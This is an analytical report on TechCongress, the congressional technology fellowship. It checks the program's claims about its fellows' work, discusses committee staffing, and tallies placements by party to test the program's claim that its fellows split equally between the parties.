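The Digital Service Fellows, Britney Lyons, Johncarlo Cerna, Alex Prokop and Liesel Bogan, worked with the modernization committee to try out a digital service for Congress. House leaders from both parties, Steny Hoyer and Kevin McCarthy, had proposed the idea. Moore told the committee the next year that the fellows had helped with gaps in its digital capacity that COVID-19 had made urgent.

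Moore's testimony is good evidence that the pilot took place, since he was speaking to the committee that had hosted it. It is weaker evidence of how well the pilot worked, because he ran the program and gave no results. The idea did survive, since by 2022 the House had its own Digital Service with a TechCongress fellow on its staff.

TechCongress also credits its fellows with "issuing" the modernization committee's recommendations for making Congress more efficient and transparent, but only the committee's members could issue them. Fellows may have helped write the recommendations, but Moore's testimony describes the fellows' digital work.

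### Altman, Haugen and the Uyghur law

TechCongress makes three more claims about well-known events without naming the fellows involved. For two of them, the placement lists don't show a fellow who obviously fits.

TechCongress says fellows helped organize a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Sam Altman. This must be the May 16, 2023 hearing, where he said government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). His next appearance, in 2025, was before a different committee, Senate Commerce (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*).

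Sen. Richard Blumenthal chaired the 2023 hearing as head of the privacy and technology subcommittee. The only fellow listed for Senate Judiciary around that time was Goel, who started in June 2022 and worked for the antitrust subcommittee. She may still have been there in May and could have helped with the hearing, but TechCongress doesn't say so. Blumenthal had an AI fellow in 2023, but that person came through a different program.

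Suarez, another fellow, was on the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security committee when it held its own AI hearing on the same day as Altman's. Her portfolio included AI, though TechCongress doesn't say whether she worked on the hearing. The witnesses included the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, and a summary posted by Stanford Law School called the hearing "arguably more important" than Altman's.

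TechCongress makes a larger claim about Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal company documents. It says its fellows managed the investigation into her allegations. *Protecting Kids Online* (2021), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, confirms that she testified on October 5, 2021, to the committee's consumer protection subcommittee, which Blumenthal chaired. Hau was the committee's fellow in the 2021 cohort, but she was on the Republican side, and her listed subjects were science, standards and supply chains. Jhaveri joined the subcommittee the following year.

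Blumenthal chaired both hearings, so a former fellow on his staff could explain both claims. His only listed fellow was Collin Anderson in 2018. TechCongress' *Collin Anderson* says he worked on cybersecurity and international human rights, but it doesn't mention either hearing or say whether he stayed on Blumenthal's staff. If TechCongress means work by a former fellow, it should say so, because readers would assume the person was a fellow at the time.

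The claim that fellows were "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has more support. The law restricts imports from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Geoffrey Cain, a journalist and 2021 fellow, served on the Republican minority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. TechCongress' *Geoffrey Cain* lists his subjects as China, technology sanctions and investigations. The Atlantic Council's *Geoffrey Cain* confirms that he advised the committee as a fellow but doesn't mention the law.

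Cain did support the law publicly during his fellowship. On November 17, 2021, he testified to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a separate body of members and officials that monitors human rights there. His testimony, *Techno-Authoritarianism* (Cain, 2021), drew on his interviews with 168 Uyghur and Kazakh refugees and urged Congress to pass the act. The version he named, H.R. 1155, had stalled in the House. UHRP, a Uyghur human rights group, lists a different version, H.R. 6256, as the one that became law on December 23.

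That makes Cain one of the bill's advocates, but not necessarily a main cause of its passage. The Senate had passed a similar bill in July, before he testified. The Dispatch's *How the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Became Law*, based on more than 21 hours of interviews with lawmakers, staff and human rights advocates, describes how activists pushed the bill forward and climate priorities hindered it. Saying that Cain "helped promote" the bill would be easier to defend than crediting him with "driving enactment."

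### Committee staffing and the change of control in 2027

Lenhart now argues that Congress needs many more permanent committee experts. A 1946 law let each standing committee hire professional staff for their expertise, regardless of party. A 1970 law then reserved some of those jobs for the minority. House committee staff fell from a peak of 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service figures that Lenhart uses.

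Most of the drop came after Republicans won the House in 1994, having promised to cut committee staff by a third. The total fell from 1,947 that year to 1,258 the next. Lenhart says the cuts also moved power from committees to the Speaker. She blames the shortage of staff for shallow investigations that consist of a letter, a press release and a hearing designed for social media, and for bills that lobbyists heavily influence or write.

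Lenhart's experience of the antitrust investigation makes her a well-informed but sympathetic critic. Her figures show that a fellowship program can do little about the shortage. House committees have lost more than 1,000 positions since 1992, and TechCongress had five fellows working for them in 2026.

The new House could start to reverse those cuts in January. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026). Democratic committee staff will become the majority staff in both chambers when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to be Speaker, has promised that Congress will be a check on the executive branch. Lenhart points out that Jeffries's list of priorities didn't include a plan to rebuild the staff Congress would need to do that.

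Most of the 2026 committee fellows will miss the switch. If they serve TechCongress's usual terms, Koch, Moar and Prabhakaran will have finished by then, while senior fellows Mango and La Chiara Landrum could stay until about early February. The switch matters more to former fellows who became committee staff. House Foreign Affairs hired Hebbar while Republicans were in charge, and Republicans will soon have fewer staff positions to fill. The China committee's future is even less certain, because the new House must decide whether to renew it.

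Committees will probably stay busy with export controls under either party. In November 2026, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Huang was already due to give an interview on December 1 to three Republican-led House committees, including Foreign Affairs and the China committee. The Foreign Affairs Democrats, who are about to take over that committee, have never hosted a TechCongress fellow, but they can recruit one when the 2027 fellows look for hosts.

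## Which members have hosted fellows, and do both parties host equally?

Fifty-two members of Congress, 32 Democrats and 20 Republicans, have hosted TechCongress fellows in their personal offices. Including committees, at least 71 fellows have worked for Democrats and 51 for Republicans. The latest cohorts have split roughly equally between the parties, as TechCongress says its fellows do, but over the program's whole history more have worked for Democrats.

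### The members

| Group | Members | Placements | Names (with number of fellows, if more than one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats | 16 | 31 | Wyden (5), Warner (5), Schatz (4), Luján (3), Padilla (2), Warren (2), Blumenthal, Coons, Gillibrand, Heinrich, Hickenlooper, Klobuchar, Ossoff, Rosen, Udall, Welch |
| Senate Republicans | 13 | 22 | Cassidy (4), Lummis (4), Rounds (3), Thune (2), Braun, Cotton, Daines, Gardner, Paul, Sasse, Schmitt, Tim Scott, Young |
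| House Democrats | 16 | 20 | Trahan (3), Pelosi (2), Slotkin (2), Beyer, Bowman, Clarke, DelBene, Summer Lee, Matsui, Moulton, Mullin, Ocasio-Cortez, Schakowsky, Sherrill, Subramanyam, Takano |
| House Republicans | 7 | 8 | Issa (2), Bilirakis, Fedorchak, Garbarino, McGuire, Pfluger, Van Epps |

Senators have hosted 53 of these 81 fellows, even though the House has more than four times as many members. Eight members have hosted three or more fellows each, for a total of 31. Bill Cassidy hosted one from each year's intake from 2021 to 2024, despite TechCongress's policy against consecutive placements.

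Two of the hosts were party leaders. As Speaker, Nancy Pelosi hosted Victoria Houed and then Marley Rafson. TechCongress says Rafson worked on various technology issues in Pelosi's leadership office. John Thune hosted Peter Terpeluk in 2020, when Thune was majority whip, and Kelsey Ritchie Frierson, who worked on AI, in 2023.

The table understates some members' experience with fellows because it leaves out fellows who worked under them on committees. Amy Klobuchar appears once, for Lauren Luo in 2025, but two earlier fellows served on the antitrust subcommittee she chaired. TechCongress' *About Us* also names Ted Cruz among the members fellows have served under. The placement lists show no fellow in his personal office, but he was the senior Republican on Senate Commerce when Andre Barbe worked for its minority staff in 2023.

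### Fellows' work in personal offices

Ron Wyden's five fellows, starting with Christopher Soghoian in 2017, mostly worked on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions. In *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (Bannan, 2021), Moore says one fellow revealed that foreign intelligence services were running fake cell towers across the street from the White House. Such towers are used to track phones or intercept calls.

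Moore didn't name the fellow, but Soghoian is the most likely candidate. Wyden asked the Department of Homeland Security about the devices in November 2017. Its reply the next year was less definite than Moore's account. The department said it had seen signs of the devices in Washington, but it did not say who was operating them.

B Cavello, Wyden's 2021 fellow, covered privacy, labor, algorithmic accountability and disability rights. In January 2026 Cavello taught the new cohort about algorithmic accountability, which TechCongress described as a legislative effort Cavello had supported. That effort was almost certainly the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to make large companies assess the effects of automated systems that help decide who gets, for example, a job or a loan. Wyden had introduced it in 2019, before Cavello arrived, so Cavello probably contributed to the revised version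 of February 2022. Neither version became law. Sophie Song, Wyden's 2023 fellow, also worked on algorithmic accountability, and he introduced the bill again that September.

At the same orientation, Lacey Strahm taught a session on national data privacy. TechCongress said she had also supported that effort during her fellowship, so she evidently worked on privacy legislation at House Energy and Commerce in 2022.

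The fullest first-hand account from a personal office is Crystal Grant's, which TechCongress published together with Christina You's *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress*. Grant, a geneticist, joined Elizabeth Warren's office in the summer of 2020 and worked from home throughout. Democrats were in the Senate minority, so she expected to achieve more through oversight than through bills. She worked on three bills, and none was introduced.

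Her oversight work went better, by her account. She studied racial bias in medical devices, and she says the Food and Drug Administration then took action. She also says research into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's statistical methods led the agency to correct its figures on COVID mortality risk for people of color. Grant doesn't say how much of this was due to her rather than to others working on the same problems.

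Republican offices have used fellows just as widely. Cassidy is a physician, and two of his four fellows worked on health data. Christian Perez analyzed Medicaid data and worked on public health IT, and Reggie Darby covered health-care cybersecurity and veterans' affairs. The other two, Jake Parker and Matthew Spence, worked on subjects such as blockchain, data privacy involving China, AI and customs modernization.

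The focus of Cynthia Lummis's fellows has shifted from financial technology toward AI. In 2021 Blake Randolph worked on fintech and space, and in 2023 Tara Burchmore supported the Senate Financial Innovation Caucus. In 2025 Matt Burtell covered AI and competition. That year Lummis also hired Connor Sandagata, a former fellow of Mike Rounds, as a permanent adviser on AI. Rounds then took another fellow, Kent Keil, to work on AI, quantum technology and workforce policy.

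Tom Cotton's office may have produced the most lasting result. Cotton and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen wrote a Technology and National Security Fellowship into the 2020 defense authorization bill, according to TechCongress's *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). The Defense Department and Congress run the fellowship jointly, on TechCongress's model. Moore told Bannan that two fellows had created it together and that it was bringing in 20 to 30 recent science and engineering graduates. Moore didn't name the two, but one may have been Aaron Barruga, Cotton's fellow in 2019.

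AI is now the most common subject for fellows with both parties. Of the 18 fellows in personal offices in 2025 and 2026, 11 had AI in their portfolios, six with Democrats and five with Republicans. The parties' emphasis differs somewhat. According to TechCongress, Nate Owens worked on AI for national security with Eric Schmitt, a Republican, while Elizabeth Merrigan worked on AI governance and online safety with Brian Schatz, a Democrat. Fellows for both parties also worked on data centers. Jeremy Yu worked on their permits and power lines for Julie Fedorchak, a Republican, and Katherine Jin worked on data centers, AI regulation and automation for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat.

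### Testing the equal-numbers claim

In March 2026 TechCongress wrote that "an equal number of fellows join Democratic and Republican congressional offices and committees." The statement came after that year's fellows had found hosts, but before TechCongress announced who they were. *About Us* has a more cautious version, that the numbers have been equal "in recent years." The placement lists give these totals:

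| Cohorts starting in | Democratic | Republican | Side not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2021 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| January 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| June 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| **Total** | **71** | **51** | **15** |

Republicans have not hosted more fellows than Democrats in any cohort. Democrats would still lead in total, 71 to 66, if all 15 unknown placements were Republican, and would lead 86 to 51 if all were Democratic.

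Other announcements show which party hosted five of the 15. TechCongress says Jack Cable served the Senate homeland security committee under its Democratic chairman, Gary Peters. Joshua Kravitz worked under Gerald Connolly at House Oversight, and TechCongress says Dev Jhaveri worked under Maria Cantwell at Senate Commerce. It lists Victoria Adofoli with Bob Menendez, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The alumni page gives the committee as her host, but if she worked in his personal office, he would be the 33rd Democratic member to host. Only Lars Schönander had a Republican host. He wrote about working for Joni Ernst at the Small Business Committee.

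That makes the total 75 for Democrats and 52 for Republicans, with ten fellows not counted for either party. Five of those ten, the four Digital Service Fellows and Jennifer Hernandez, worked on technology for Congress or the House as an institution and arguably belong to neither party. Even if the other five all worked for Republicans, Democrats would lead 75 to 57.

Almost all of the gap comes from personal offices. Republicans lead in committee placements by 21 to 20 on the original count, but Democrats lead by 24 to 22 with the five extra cases. Democrats lead by 31 to 22 in Senate personal offices and by 20 to 8 in House personal offices, where no Republican hosted a fellow until 2021. Control of the House doesn't seem to affect the split there, which was 10 to 4 through 2022 and has also been 10 to 4 since Republicans took over in 2023.

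The claim is better supported if "recent years" means the last two or three. The 2025 cohort split evenly because four of its six committee fellows joined Republican staff, offsetting a Democratic lead in personal offices. The 2024 and 2026 cohorts had odd numbers of fellows, so the closest possible splits were 7 to 6 and 8 to 7. They would have reached those splits if Jhonatan Ewunetie, Dean Alderucci and La Chiara Landrum all worked for Republicans.

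That is quite possible. All three were at House committees that Republicans controlled, and Landrum helped track full committee proceedings, which sounds like work for the majority staff, who run the meetings. But TechCongress could settle this by saying which staff each of them joined.

### Why Democrats host more

The clearest statement of TechCongress's intent is from Christina You, the former intern, who wrote that "we strive to have party parity in each of our cohorts." Since offices and fellows choose each other, TechCongress can't assign half the fellows to each party. It could try to select a politically mixed cohort or put more effort into introducing fellows to Republican offices, but it has never publicly explained how it pursues balance.

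Fellows' preferences probably play some part. TechCongress encourages them to use interviews to find out whether an office's politics fit theirs. A few seem to have followed their earlier affiliations. Kravitz (2021), in *Meet the Scholars 2021*, described working as a deputy data director on Jon Ossoff's Senate campaign before he joined a Democratic chairman's subcommittee. Schönander came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and worked for a Republican. If most fellows lean Democratic, choices like these would place more of them in Democratic offices. But two cases can't show that, and TechCongress doesn't publish fellows' party affiliations.

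TechCongress' *Measuring Diversity* reports for the 2018, 2020 and 2022 cohorts give the shares of women, people of color, LGBTQ+ people and veterans at each stage of selection. They don't break down applicants by party or ideology, so they can't show whether Republicans are scarce among applicants or drop out later. Moore says in *Building Representative Government* that reviewers don't see applicants' political ideology in the first round. This protects conservatives from bias at that stage, but it also keeps TechCongress from using that round to balance a cohort politically.

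There is a little evidence that TechCongress recruits on the right. In May 2026, it advertised the fellowship through America's Future, a network for young conservatives and libertarians (TechCongress, 2026). The advertisement doesn't show how many conservatives applied. Khan's review of eleven years of recruitment covers impostor syndrome, new kinds of technical expertise and applicants' use of AI, but not party.

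Demand from offices is harder to judge, because the lists include only successful matches and so don't distinguish offices that wanted a fellow and got none from those that never asked. Republicans in general are clearly interested, since their committee staffs have hosted about as many fellows as the Democrats', and Cassidy and Lummis have hosted more than most Democrats. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* gives committee assignments as the main motive for hosting, and these don't obviously favor either party. The shortage is among House Republicans' personal offices, and nobody has published evidence on why so few of them take fellows.

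Some of the gap could also be luck. If each of the 127 placements with a known side had been decided by a coin toss, a gap of at least 75 to 52 would occur about one time in 20. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but it could. A program that had successfully aimed for parity throughout should have come closer to an even split than coin tosses would.

### The criticism of TechCongress as left-leaning

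InfluenceWatch, a website published by the conservative Capital Research Center, disputes TechCongress's description of itself as truly nonpartisan. It points out that Moore was a Democratic staffer, that New America and the Ford Foundation supported the launch, and that TechCongress had adopted diversity, equity and inclusion as a core value. It regards those principles, and New America, as left of center. None of this evidence concerns where fellows were placed.

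New America's *Travis Moore* confirms that Moore was Rep. Henry Waxman's legislative director, and credits him with Congress's first digital communications fellowship and first staff conference. InfluenceWatch, citing TechCongress's own website, adds that the fellowship was called the Democratic Academy Fellowship and that the conference, "Dem Confab," was for Democratic staff. These details show that Moore's early connections were among Democrats, but not that TechCongress favors Democrats now. InfluenceWatch acknowledges that TechCongress works with both parties.

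TechCongress doesn't appear to have answered InfluenceWatch directly. In *About Us*, it defends itself more generally by saying that it takes no policy positions and avoids candidates with narrow agendas. It accepts no money from companies, gets no more than a quarter of its budget from any one funder, and gives funders no say over fellows or their hosts. These rules are sensible, but they still allow money from wealthy individuals. InfluenceWatch reports that Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a major Democratic donor, provided some of the initial funding. Moore has mentioned that his father worked for the Republican staff of a Senate committee, but that is weak evidence of how he runs TechCongress.

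InfluenceWatch would have had a stronger case if it had counted placements. Its sources date from September 2023, when the count was 53 fellows with Democrats and 35 with Republicans, including cases settled by other announcements. TechCongress has since reworded its core value, which now says that "ideological diversity" should be central to its work, but the split in known placements hasn't changed much. In the three cohorts since September 2023, 22 fellows were placed with Democrats and 17 with Republicans. The Democratic share was about 56 percent, compared with 60 percent before. If the three unresolved fellows were all with Republicans, the recent split would be 22 to 20.
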